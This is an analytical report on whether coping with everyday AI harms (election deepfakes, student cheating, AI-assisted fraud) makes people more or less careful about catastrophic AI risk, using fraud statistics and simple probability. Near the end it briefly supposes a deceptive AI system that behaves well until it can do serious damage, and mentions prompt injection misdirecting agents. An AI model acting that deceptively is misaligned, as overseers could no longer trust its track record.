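# Handling everyday AI harms and complacency about catastrophic risk

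## What is claimed about small harms and large risks

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, most people have met artificial intelligence as a chatbot, a writing aid and sometimes a nuisance. Fraudsters clone voices, students hand in AI-written essays, and fake videos circulate online. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, reports that the AI Incident Database, a public register of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, holds over 1,000 entries. The overview also lists a fake video of the Ukrainian president surrendering among the notable incidents. Over the same years, researchers and company heads have warned of much larger dangers, such as AI helping a small group make a pandemic weapon or AI systems escaping human control.

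Living with small harms from AI could make people take the large risks less seriously or more seriously. The complacency claim is that as societies cope with scams and fakes, AI comes to look like any other regulated product, and people become less concerned about rare, very large harms than the evidence warrants. The familiarity claim is that people who have seen AI do damage find it easier to believe that AI could do great damage, and to act on that belief.

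The complacency and familiarity claims are about how present harms affect attention to future ones. They are easy to confuse with a dispute about the reverse effect. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Distraction Argument and finds no evidence for one of its premises, that such talk drives up investment in AI.

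### Iterative deployment

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, based a release policy partly on the familiarity claim. The policy, called iterative deployment, is to release AI systems in steps so that society can adapt to each before the next arrives. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI explains that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person across mental work) to arrive in a single jump. If it does, people can learn little about AGI from today's systems, and the only useful way to practice is to treat weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says this thinking is why it at first withheld GPT-2, a 2019 language model, for fear of malicious use. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and therefore thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one while people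 use it.

OpenAI's earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* is more explicit about what the public is supposed to gain. It argues that a gradual transition lets people and institutions "personally experience the benefits and downsides" of AI and put regulation in place while the stakes are still fairly low. It also argues that a gradual transition leaves fewer situations in which humanity has only one chance to get it right. *Three Observations*, an essay by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, similarly says that the company launches products "early and often" partly so that society and the technology can develop together.

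OpenAI qualified its position, writing that it would significantly change its plans if the downsides of deployment came to outweigh the upsides, and that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that the policy also suits a company that sells access to its models. This commercial motive is a reason to want independent evidence, though it does not refute the argument.

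The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction threat, objects on other grounds. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, its developers should wait until they know how to avoid that, rather than work it out along the way. This objection does not depend on people becoming complacent, because even an alarmed society could not learn from a failure that nobody survived.

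### The terms

A *manageable harm* is a recurring harm from AI that is limited in size and that people can correct afterwards. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, includes an example in which critics accused the magazine Sports Illustrated of publishing articles under fake, AI-generated authors. A publisher can withdraw such articles and apologise.

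A *catastrophic risk* is the chance of a harm so large that it could be only partly corrected afterwards, or not at all, such as mass deaths from an AI-designed pathogen or loss of human control over AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses "catastrophic" more narrowly, for harms that reach roughly a tenth of humanity but still allow recovery, and calls irrecoverable harms "existential". Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on both sides of the debate use the two words interchangeably. The wider sense covers both kinds of harm and suits this dispute, which is about whether harms can be corrected. *Tail risk* is the part of a risk that lies in its rarest and most severe outcomes. Swoboda and colleagues mention a system for designing medicines that could just as easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, and that possibility is its tail risk even if its daily use is harmless.

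*Habituation* means reacting less strongly to something because of repeated exposure to it. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes something similar. Many at the company found it strange "how much daily life just kept going" when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human.

*Complacency* is less concern or precaution than the evidence about a risk warrants. People can become less concerned and still take precautions. Somebody who no longer flinches at scam calls, for example, may still judge them accurately and hang up. A standard example of complacency is NASA's handling of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers had seen erosion in the shuttle's O-ring seals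 on earlier flights, and that NASA came to treat each safe return as support for the next launch.

*Normalization* means coming to treat AI as one more ordinary product under ordinary rules. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compare the defences society needs against AI disruption with seatbelts, traffic laws and drivers' licences. They also want an international body that could slow frontier development when needed. The *normalization of deviance* in Barkett and colleagues' title is a narrower idea, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the *Challenger* case. It describes how an organisation repeatedly breaks a safety norm without terrible consequences until the breach becomes the norm. Ordinary normalization may be sensible, as with a spelling checker, which needs no safety agency.

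### The complacency claim, link by link

Take a wave of fraud with cloned voices. The claim needs five things to happen.

1. A harm occurs: criminals imitate relatives on the telephone and empty bank accounts.
2. Somebody handles it: banks add checks, police make arrests, and losses stay bearable.
3. People conclude that society can handle harms from AI.
4. They extend this conclusion to harms of another kind, such as an engineered pathogen or a system that nobody can switch off.
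5. Precaution falls: voters lose interest, legislators drop bills, companies test less.

The argument depends mostly on extending success with everyday AI harms to catastrophic ones, and the reasoning before that step may be sound. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) grants that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all built institutions that manage their hazards, and counts this as a reason for caution about predictions of doom. But past adaptation shows only that institutions can improve, and they can improve every year and still fall behind what they have to control.

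Some people openly defend extending the lessons of smaller harms to catastrophic risks. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares what two computer scientists told the podcaster Lex Fridman. Yann LeCun argued that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history, so catastrophic AI risks are overstated and manageable. In a separate episode, Roman Yampolskiy argued that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but get no second chance with existential risks. The paper lists, among the roots of their disagreement, whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to harms that nobody can undo. OpenAI drew a similar comparison in November 2025. It wrote that cybersecurity cut the risks of the internet to "a level society could live with", and that AI will need something analogous whether it develops like earlier technologies or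 much faster. In the same text, though, it doubted that typical regulation could do much about the faster case. Whether this reasoning makes LeCun or OpenAI complacent depends on how good the inference is.

The charge of complacency also appears in Koçak and colleagues' material. They used several language models to break down what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026, into premises and conclusions, and then to group the arguments by causal story. In one of the pessimistic stories, people do not grasp the danger viscerally and the absence of past catastrophe makes them complacent. Researchers and institutions fall into denial, development continues without enough safeguards, and fewer solutions remain. Six arguments by six speakers fit this story, compared with fourteen by twelve speakers for the story in which a misaligned superintelligence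 has no use for humans. The wording comes from the models' summary, not from the guests, and the study maps the arguments without judging whether they are sound. More importantly for this report, these speakers start from a catastrophe that has not happened, whereas the claim that handling everyday harms breeds complacency starts from a harm that happened and that somebody dealt with.

Barkett and colleagues come closer to discussing handled harms, but in organisations rather than among the public. In their account of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, operators had spent years fixing minor anomalies with improvised workarounds. These worked, became standard practice, and left the operators unprepared for a combination of faults outside their training. They see the same "false assurance from prior success" in AI companies today, where each generation of models released without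 catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. Johann Rehberger makes a related observation about AI products in an essay that Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, quotes at length. Rehberger says companies let language models take consequential actions, usually without trouble, and then drop human oversight because "it worked last time".

Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence is consistent with drift but does not prove it. Departures of safety researchers and revisions of company safety policies would look much the same if the companies were learning under difficult conditions. Their theory also includes three mechanisms besides false assurance: pressure to ship, poor communication inside firms, and overseers who grow too close to those they oversee. Any of these could weaken precaution even if nobody felt reassured. A company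 that tests less because a rival is about to release has not necessarily become complacent in the sense meant here.

### The familiarity claim, link by link

The same voice fraud can start another chain.

1. The harm makes danger concrete: "AI risk" now means a phone call that a neighbour received.
2. It creates victims and advocates, who testify, sue and organise.
3. Their pressure produces laws and agencies: reporting duties, liability, inspectors who understand the technology.
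4. Legislators and officials extend these to larger harms.

OpenAI states the first step in this chain most directly. *Our approach to AI safety* says that iterative deployment had brought stakeholders into the conversation about AI "more effectively than if they hadn't had firsthand experience with these tools". That experience includes pleasant experience, and nobody observed how stakeholders would have engaged without it, so the claim is better read as a hypothesis than as a finding.

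*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defends a version of the familiarity claim that depends less on how people feel. It argues that managing AI harms in the near term builds knowledge of how to manage them before greater risks materialise, and it mentions both preparation for biological and cyber threats and public education about scams and fake content. A country could gain this knowledge even as its citizens became calmer. The familiarity claim therefore includes at least two separate claims, one about alarm and one about competence, and each needs its own evidence.

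*Challenger* is again the favourite precedent for the link from harm to reform. *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster?* (Pike, 2025) describes the aftermath: a presidential commission within days, a shuttle fleet grounded for over two years, and an overhaul of NASA's technology and safety culture. The same accident can be used for both claims because Barkett and colleagues look at the years before it and Pike looks at the years after. It is still an awkward precedent for the familiarity claim, because the reform was brought about by seven deaths on live television and not by the minor damage on earlier flights.

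An incident can also draw attention without producing public lessons. *From Incidents to Insights* examined 163 reports of responses in the AI Incident Database, covering 48 incidents. Controversy attracted attention, since the three incidents with by far the most responses were public scandals. But the organisations promised to learn and improve without telling the public what they had learnt or what they would do differently. They may have changed more than they announced, but promises without details give advocates and legislators little they can use.

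*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a game-theoretic model of the race to AGI to challenge the assumption that people who believe in a risk will act on it. In the model, competitors raise their estimate of the damage a catastrophe would do after a "warning shot", a limited disaster that many people expect will do for AI what Chernobyl did for nuclear power. Their behaviour hardly changes, because the race is winner-takes-all and holding back still means losing nearly everything. Changing the payoffs would change their behaviour, for instance through liability rules that governments adopt in response to the disaster. The result depends on the winner-takes-all assumption and might not hold if second place were worth having. But it shows how experience could convince people of a catastrophic risk without leading them to act on it.

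Small harms may also wear institutions out. In *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, Lahlou (2025) argues that large volumes of synthetic media, disrupted labour markets and opaque systems overwhelm governments and citizens, leaving them less able to deal with existential risks. The paper is a conceptual argument without new data. If it is right, precaution could fall while worry stays high, and anyone who looked only at precaution would mistake exhaustion for complacency.

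### Three experiences that look alike from outside

"We have lived with AI for years and we are fine" can rest on quite different histories.

In some cases, defenders limited the damage from an attack, and others can inspect how they did it. These cases are evidence about defences, at least against attacks of that kind and strength. OpenAI's example of cybersecurity is one of them.

GPT-2 is the usual example of a feared harm that never came, and OpenAI now cites its treatment of the model as a case of "outsized caution" relative to a system's apparent power. But a harm can fail to appear because the fear was mistaken, because the precaution worked, or because the system was still too weak. The history of the GPT-2 case is also disputed. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the company's safety post but accused it of rewriting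 that history "in a concerning way". The podcast guests who worry about the absence of past catastrophe are also talking about feared harms that never came.

Sometimes people merely got used to a harm, which is not evidence of how dangerous it is. NASA kept flying the shuttle even though its O-rings kept eroding. Willison worries that companies have similarly stopped treating prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, as alarming, even though the weakness remains.

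Keeping these apart also narrows the disagreement. Willison asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm. He seems to accept both that people become less careful when they see no harm and that a visible harm would make them more careful. These views are consistent. The two claims conflict when a harm is visible and then contained, because people may remember either the harm or its containment. Psychologists face a similar question with near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but by chance did not.

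### What each claim predicts

A drop in concern doesn't necessarily mean complacency, since people may have been too worried before. The predictions below therefore cover only whether concern and precaution rise or fall. Barkett and colleagues propose a test of whether companies are learning or their standards are drifting. Revisions to safety policies should follow new safety information if companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and grow more permissive if standards are drifting. In the row on polls, "salience" means how high an issue ranks among the things people say matter to them or vote on.

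| Evidence | The complacency claim predicts | The familiarity claim predicts | Would not decide between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | People who read about a contained AI harm rate catastrophe as less likely, or support fewer precautions, than people who did not | The same readers rate catastrophe as more likely, or support more precautions | Readers change their minds only about the harm they read about |
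| Polls | As people meet more small harms, their concern about catastrophe falls | Concern about small and large harms rises together, and catastrophic risk gains salience | Users of AI worry less than non-users (calmer people may simply use it more) |
| Laws and company rules | Rules on scams and fakes multiply while rules on the most severe harms stall or loosen | Legislators extend duties and agencies from small harms to large ones | A law on catastrophic harm whose supporters never mention small harms |
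| Reactions to incidents | Companies and governments patch the fault and move on, with less alarm each time | Each incident brings measures that reach beyond the particular fault | A pause that ends once engineers fix the fault |

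## Whether misinformation, cheating and fraud were in fact managed

The complacency claim assumes that somebody handled the small harms. Whether that is true depends on whether the harm is election fakes, AI-written coursework or AI-assisted fraud.

A harm is *contained* if defenders kept the damage small, and only this outcome counts as success in handling AI. A harm is *smaller than feared* if it never reached the predicted scale, and *persisting and tolerated* if it continues at a substantial level and institutions keep operating despite it, even if they also fight it.

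### Election fakes

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk and warned that AI was amplifying it. That month, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a New Orleans street magician said he had made the audio in 20 minutes for $1.

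Later counts found much less than the warnings suggested. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, covers every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to read out messages he had typed. These 39 cases weren't all harmless, since they include chatbots that gave voters wrong answers. For the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI, using actors, voice impersonators or photo editors, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each case.

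Fakes made with ordinary editing were also far more common. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, which found them seven times as often as AI-generated content in the US election, and report a ratio above twenty to one in Bangladesh. PolitiFact's post-election review of the US vote quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who said AI did not drive two of the main false stories of the final weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. It also quotes another researcher, Daniel Schiff, who thought deepfakes had been fairly effective at stirring up partisan hostility.

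These counts have weaknesses. Seventy-eight cases is surprisingly few for a year of elections, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have many gaps. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries over a somewhat longer period. Such lists omit any fake that fooled everyone, and they can't measure how many votes changed. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted this outcome in earlier essays, so they were not neutral judges, although readers can check their cost estimates case by case.

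Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI misinformation did limited damage in 2024 because the hard part of political misinformation is getting people to see and believe it, and AI makes neither much easier. People who spread a false story mostly agree with it already and don't need a convincing video. If this is right, forecasters had misjudged what makes misinformation work, and the damage stayed limited without anyone containing it.

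The Biden robocall is the closest example of containment. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind it $6 million under long-standing robocall rules, and PolitiFact observes that it stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The fine may have deterred imitators, but one case isn't enough to establish that. A New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant of the criminal charges in June 2025.

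The counts stop in 2024, and video generators have improved since. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fabricated news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Meta took the video down and Connolly won easily. The fake was convincing and did not decide the election, but this is only one case, and the race was not close. "Smaller than feared" fairly describes AI election misinformation in 2024, but it shouldn't be applied to other kinds of fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan describe sexual images made without consent, and politicians dismissing genuine recordings as AI-made, as real dangers outside their analysis.

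### Cheating

In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, the Atlantic published Stephen Marche's essay *The College Essay Is Dead*. The fear was that students would stop writing their own work and teachers wouldn't be able to tell.

Early surveys of students suggested that cheating had changed little. *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (Lee, Pope and colleagues, 2024) compared how much cheating American high school students admitted to in anonymous surveys before and after ChatGPT appeared. For years, some 60 to 70 per cent had reported at least one kind of cheating in the previous month. In 2023 the share was about the same or slightly lower.

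This is good evidence against a sudden wave of new cheats, but weaker evidence about how much each student cheats. A student who used to copy a few homework answers and now has a chatbot write whole essays counts once in both years. The 2023 surveys also took place when many students had barely tried the tools. In Britain, the Higher Education Policy Institute's *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* found that 88 per cent of undergraduates had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. Much of that use is legitimate, such as asking for an explanation of a concept, so the 88 per cent is not a cheating rate. But the increase does make a survey from early 2023 a poor guide to later years.

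Official figures for AI cheating did rise. The Guardian asked British universities for their records and published the results in June 2025 as *Revealed: Thousands of UK university students caught cheating using AI*. Universities had confirmed about 5.1 cases of AI cheating per 1,000 students in 2023–24, up from 1.6 a year earlier, and partial figures pointed to about 7.5 for 2024–25. Confirmed plagiarism fell from 19 cases per 1,000 students in 2019–20 to 15.2 in 2023–24, and seemed to be heading for about 8.5 in 2024–25. Together, the two kinds came to roughly 19 cases per 1,000 students in 2019–20, 20 in 2023–24 and a projected 16 in 2024–25. Students who might once have copied from a website may have switched to a chatbot.

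But these figures count only the students whom universities caught. More than a quarter of the universities that answered did not yet record AI misuse separately in 2023–24. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence "infiltration" of a university examinations system*, Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted answers written entirely by AI, under the names of invented students, to unsupervised online exams in five psychology modules at a British university. Markers failed to flag 94 per cent of the submissions and on average gave them better grades than real students got. If detection was similarly poor elsewhere, the combined figure could have fallen because students moved to a form of cheating that universities rarely notice.

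The share of students who cheat at all did not jump in 2023, so on that narrow point the harm was smaller than feared. But the fear that teachers would be unable to recognise AI-written work proved largely correct. None of these studies shows that schools or universities brought AI cheating under control, and both went on awarding grades and degrees. The cheating is better described as persisting and tolerated than as contained, though the newest of these figures date from 2025.

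### Fraud

Losses from fraud are easier to count. The consultancy Deloitte projected in *Generative AI is expected to magnify the risk of deepfakes and other fraud in banking* (2024) that generative AI could help push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. Growth at a constant rate would put 2025 losses at about $22 billion. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $20.9 billion for that year, 26 per cent more than in 2024.

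The projected total therefore looks roughly right so far, but it is much less clear whether AI caused the increase. The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report for 2025. Of about a million complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. That is about 2 per cent of complaints and 4 per cent of losses. Comparing AI-related losses with the FBI's list of total losses shows that the share varies by type of fraud.

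| Type of fraud (US, 2025) | Total reported loss | Loss in complaints that mention AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | about 7% |
| Business email compromise (fake payment requests to firms) | $3 billion | $30 million | about 1% |
| Technical and customer support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | about 1% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | about 2% |
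| Employment | $363 million | almost $13 million | about 4% |

The best-known AI scam, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, accounts for little of this. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to such distress scams.

All of these are probably undercounts. The FBI applies the AI label only when the person complaining mentions AI, and it says many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Of the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud whom an FBI operation contacted in 2025, 78 per cent didn't even know they were being scammed. The figures also include some overcounting, because a mention of AI doesn't show that the scam would have failed without it, and some complaints may concern worthless products advertised as AI. The true share of losses that AI caused could be well above 4 per cent, but nobody has measured it.

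The Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of American online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148 billion, including $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so AI's share is still about 4 per cent. The federation built its estimate on the FBI's data, so it isn't an independent check on that share.

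The timing of the increase also makes it hard to blame AI for most of it. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, shows that the fraud losses consumers reported about tripled between 2020 and 2022, to nearly $9 billion. They reached $15.9 billion in 2025. ChatGPT only appeared at the end of 2022, so losses were rising steeply before criminals had good generative AI. The FTC attributes the trend largely to more people losing $100,000 or more. AI may have kept the rise going, but these figures can't isolate its effect.

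British losses to payment fraud have barely grown. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the trade body for British banks, puts them at £1.28 billion in 2025, 4 per cent more than in 2024 but below the 2021 peak of £1.31 billion. Cases reached a record of almost 4.1 million, most of them small card frauds. Banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take without the customer's authorisation.

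Some of the British decline is in the types of fraud where cloned voices should help criminals most. Losses to fraudsters posing as bank staff or police fell to their lowest since 2020, and losses to those posing as a company's chief executive fell to their lowest since 2021. Telephone banking fraud was the lowest UK Finance has ever reported. Yet the City of London Police (2026), who lead on fraud nationally, describe victims who believe that criminals used cloned voices to get past telephone banking security. Criminals may have done so in individual cases without much effect on the total. For scams that redirect a payment, UK Finance points to warnings and to checks that the name on an account matches the intended payee. These defences look like real containment, but they work against impostors in general, so we can't tell from them how many impostors used AI.

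Investment, romance and purchase scams have grown as these declined, and all caused record losses in 2025. Warnings do little to stop them, because the victim trusts the scammer and intends to pay that particular person. British victims report AI most often in investment fraud, typically a fake video of a celebrity endorsing a scheme. But some of the losses recorded in 2025 come from scams that began years earlier, since victims can take that long to discover them.

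City of London Police received 956 reports in 2025–26 in which British victims named AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before, and the losses in them rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Victims learning to recognise AI may explain part of the rise. The 2025–26 losses equal about four days of investment fraud at the rate given in City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025*. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports that UK Finance, which represents banks, nonetheless blames AI for making fraud easier to commit. Banks have an interest in how people explain these losses, since they refund many victims and want technology companies to share the cost.

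Fraud as a whole persists and is tolerated. Banks have contained parts of it, but total losses are flat in Britain and rising in the United States. Fraud that victims recognise as AI-made has not exploded in either country.

### What people could learn from each outcome

Of the cases here, only some kinds of bank fraud were clearly contained, and few people outside banks follow the figures for telephone banking losses. The complacency claim is that containing harms makes people more confident, which may be true. But if the public has become more confident about AI because institutions handled its early harms, that confidence is based on less evidence of success than the claim assumes.

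Election fakes could lower concern in a different way, because people may distrust warnings after a forecast fails. Similar forecasts had failed before 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan list alarms raised before the 2020 US election and after Meta released its LLaMA language model in 2023. Somebody who remembers these might discount the next warning about AI, even one about engineered pathogens from experts who never said anything about elections. Concern about catastrophic risk would then fall although nobody had managed a harm. Researchers couldn't tell from a poll that recorded the fall whether people distrusted warnings or trusted institutions, but the two call for different remedies. Better forecasting might restore trust in warnings, but it wouldn't affect someone who thinks regulators have AI under control.

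Living with everyday AI harms may leave people resigned. A teacher who can't prove that a chatbot wrote an essay, or a pensioner who has lost savings to a fake celebrity, has little reason to think that AI is under control, but may still stop expecting anyone to do something about it. Precaution could then fall while worry stays high, as with the exhaustion that Lahlou describes. How people respond may depend largely on who bears the loss. In the first year of Britain's reimbursement rules for customers whom criminals trick into making a payment, victims got back 88 per cent of the losses that the rules covered. City AM puts the share at 61 per cent of all such losses in 2025. Victims of the same harm could reasonably draw opposite conclusions about whether institutions cope, depending on whether they got a refund.

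The FBI's figures are a problem for both claims. People can learn about AI from a fraud only if they know it involved AI, and about 98 per cent of the Americans who complained to the FBI in 2025 did not mention AI.

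## How far a record of handled harms should lower concern

Someone who worries less about AI after banks contain a wave of fraud isn't complacent if the containment is good evidence that AI is less dangerous than it looked. We can use simple probability to get a rough estimate of how strong that evidence is, and then compare the result with how people actually judge rare events. The probabilities in the two calculations below are illustrative, not estimates of any real risk.

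### Ten handled harms

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI carries a serious tail risk. Small harms then occur one after another, and institutions handle each with probability 0.9 if the risk is absent and 0.8 if it is present. The probabilities might differ because a world exposed to an AI catastrophe has weaker defences, and so fails more often on small harms too.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to apply with odds. A 10 per cent belief means odds of 1 to 9. Each handled harm multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.9, because a success is slightly less likely if the tail risk is real. After ten successes:

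odds = 1/9 × (0.8/0.9)^10 ≈ 0.034

This is a probability of about 3.3 per cent, so a large drop in concern would be justified.

Suppose institutions handle small harms with probability 0.9 whether or not the tail risk exists. Each success then multiplies the odds of the tail risk by 1, so a 10 per cent belief in it stays at 10 per cent however many successes follow. Anyone reassured by that record would be complacent. The record should lower concern only if handling small harms is *diagnostic* of large ones, meaning more likely in a world without the large risk than in a world with it. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about much the same question.

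Most people should probably be unsure which of them is right. One way to represent this is to split the original 10 per cent in half, with 5 per cent for a tail risk that also makes small harms harder to handle and 5 per cent for a hidden tail risk that doesn't affect them. Ten successes then lower the total to 6.8 per cent. More successes can nearly rule out the first risk, but they are no evidence against the hidden one, so the total never falls below about 5.3 per cent. An engineered pathogen is a plausible hidden risk, since a bank's payment checks have no bearing on it.

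An unhandled harm should change our level of concern more than a handled one. If how well everyday AI harms are handled is evidence about catastrophic risk, one unhandled harm doubles the estimated odds of a catastrophe, and it takes about six handled harms to cancel that increase.

| Harms handled, out of ten | Belief in a tail risk if handling is diagnostic | If it is not | If either is equally likely |
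|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | 10% | 6.8% |
| 9 | 7.1% | 10% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 14.8% | 10% | 12.4% |

The estimate therefore depends heavily on what counts as handled. Banks contained some kinds of fraud, universities mostly failed to contain AI cheating, and election fakes hardly tested anyone's defences. Someone who treats these cases as diagnostic and scores all three as successes should lower their estimate from 10 per cent to 7.2 per cent. If they instead score the bank fraud as a success and the cheating as a failure, and leave out the fakes, they should raise it from 10 per cent to 16.5 per cent.

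### Three hundred incidents without a catastrophe

A simpler argument for reassurance is that nothing terrible has happened yet. Under the statistical rule of three, if an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. With 300 AI incidents and no catastrophe, the bound is about 1 per cent per incident, because at that rate the chance of getting through all 300 without a catastrophe is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. At any higher rate, the chance would be lower.

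The same calculation applies to the next 300 incidents. If the rate were 1 per cent, which a clean record of 300 can't rule out, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one catastrophe.

This is an upper bound, and the true rate could be zero. A less extreme estimate comes from the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. It starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. After 300 clean incidents, it gives a chance of about 0.3 per cent that the next incident will be a catastrophe, and about 50 per cent that at least one of the next 300 will be. The starting assumption is too pessimistic for most kinds of accident, but a clean record is still weak evidence that an equally long future will be free of catastrophe.

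*Challenger* is a real example with a much shorter record. The shuttle fleet had flown 24 missions safely before the accident, which could only rule out a failure rate above roughly 12 per cent per flight. NASA was right that each safe return was some evidence of safety, but 24 safe returns provided little.

For AI, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) keeps an incident tracker with over 1,400 entries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). None of these incidents killed a million people, so the rule of three would put the upper bound on that outcome at about 0.2 per cent per incident. This shouldn't be taken as a real bound, because the database holds only incidents that somebody noticed and wrote down, and they are not independent trials. Even a rate this low would be alarming if incidents became common. At 0.2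 per cent each, 100 incidents a year would mean an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe in that year, and 1,000 would mean about 86 per cent.

### When the inference fails

Both calculations assume that future incidents resemble past ones. AI systems change quickly, and a clean record with chatbots is limited evidence about agents that carry out long tasks on their own. If a new generation is a new kind of system, the count restarts at zero, and after its first 30 incidents the upper bound is back at about 10 per cent. Some of the old record should probably carry over, because successive systems share designs, developers and safety methods, but carrying over all of it is too generous. A system capable of deception might also cause little visible trouble until it could do serious damage, in which case its earlier good behaviour would be poor evidence of safety.

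Incidents also share causes. If the same payment check stops ten waves of fraud, that should count as closer to one success than to ten. A single success lowers belief in the diagnostic case only from 10 per cent to 9.0 per cent. Shared causes can also make future incidents worse than past ones. Past incidents may have come one at a time, but a flaw in a model that thousands of companies use could affect all of them at once.

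Inferring from a record of handled harms that there is less to worry about fails most seriously for harms that cannot be repaired. Much of the handling happens after the harm, when a bank refunds a customer or a regulator fines a caller. The success of these remedies is no evidence about irreparable harms. Only the record of prevention is relevant to those, and a success rate that is good enough for fraud can be far too low for a worse harm. British banks stop 70 per cent of unauthorised fraud, which is respectable, but stopping only 70 per cent of attempts to release a pandemic pathogen would be a disaster.

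A record of handling small harms deserves most weight when the larger harm would come from similar systems, face the same defences, and leave time for repair. For example, the record of checks that match an account name to the intended payee is reasonable evidence about bigger payment scams but almost no evidence about loss of control over AI.

### Small failures as a warning

Frequent small failures can also be a reason for more concern, even if somebody deals with each one. This is true when small and large failures share a cause, such as rushed testing or software that outsiders can easily trick. Prompt injection is a likely example. The weakness that lets a hidden instruction extract one person's emails might let another instruction misdirect an agent with access to far more important systems.

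Under Bayes' rule, both the number of incidents and the share that institutions handle are evidence about the tail risk. If a year with many incidents is twice as likely when the tail risk is real, such a year doubles the odds of that risk and cancels the reassurance from about six handled harms. Someone who remembers only that "we coped every time" ignores the number of incidents. But that number can rise simply because more people use AI, so a rise in failures per use would be more worrying than a rise in the total.

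Ordinary fraud could even lead directly to a larger harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI experts to explain their estimates of different risks. One described criminals using AI to manipulate someone with privileged access to critical infrastructure, which could disrupt hospitals, the electric grid or water systems. The expert gave harm of this severity a 5 per cent chance. This is one person's judgement, but everyday scams work by the same mechanism.

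Small failures can reduce overall danger if people repair the cause. Fixing the underlying software may also protect against larger attacks, while a refund leaves the weakness in place. A count of handled harms that treats refunds and fixes alike is therefore a poor measure of how much safety has improved.

### Small harms that add up

Small harms might also add up to a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) proposes the idea of *accumulative risk*, in which smaller AI risks that don't look existential build up until they pass critical thresholds. These are mostly the risks that people discuss as AI ethics or social harm. The paper offers this idea as an alternative to the conventional view, which the philosopher Toby Ord states explicitly, that an existential catastrophe is a single decisive event.

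If this argument is right, handled harms still matter, because handling rarely removes all the damage. Suppose institutions repair nine-tenths of each harm and the rest never fades. Ten handled harms then leave as much damage as one unhandled harm. The argument therefore depends on whether the remaining damage fades. A bank can replace stolen money, but students who never learnt to write, or a public that no longer believes genuine recordings, may take much longer to recover. The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that damage becomes irreversible at a certain level. Without some reason to believe that, accumulation might only mean a great many small harms.

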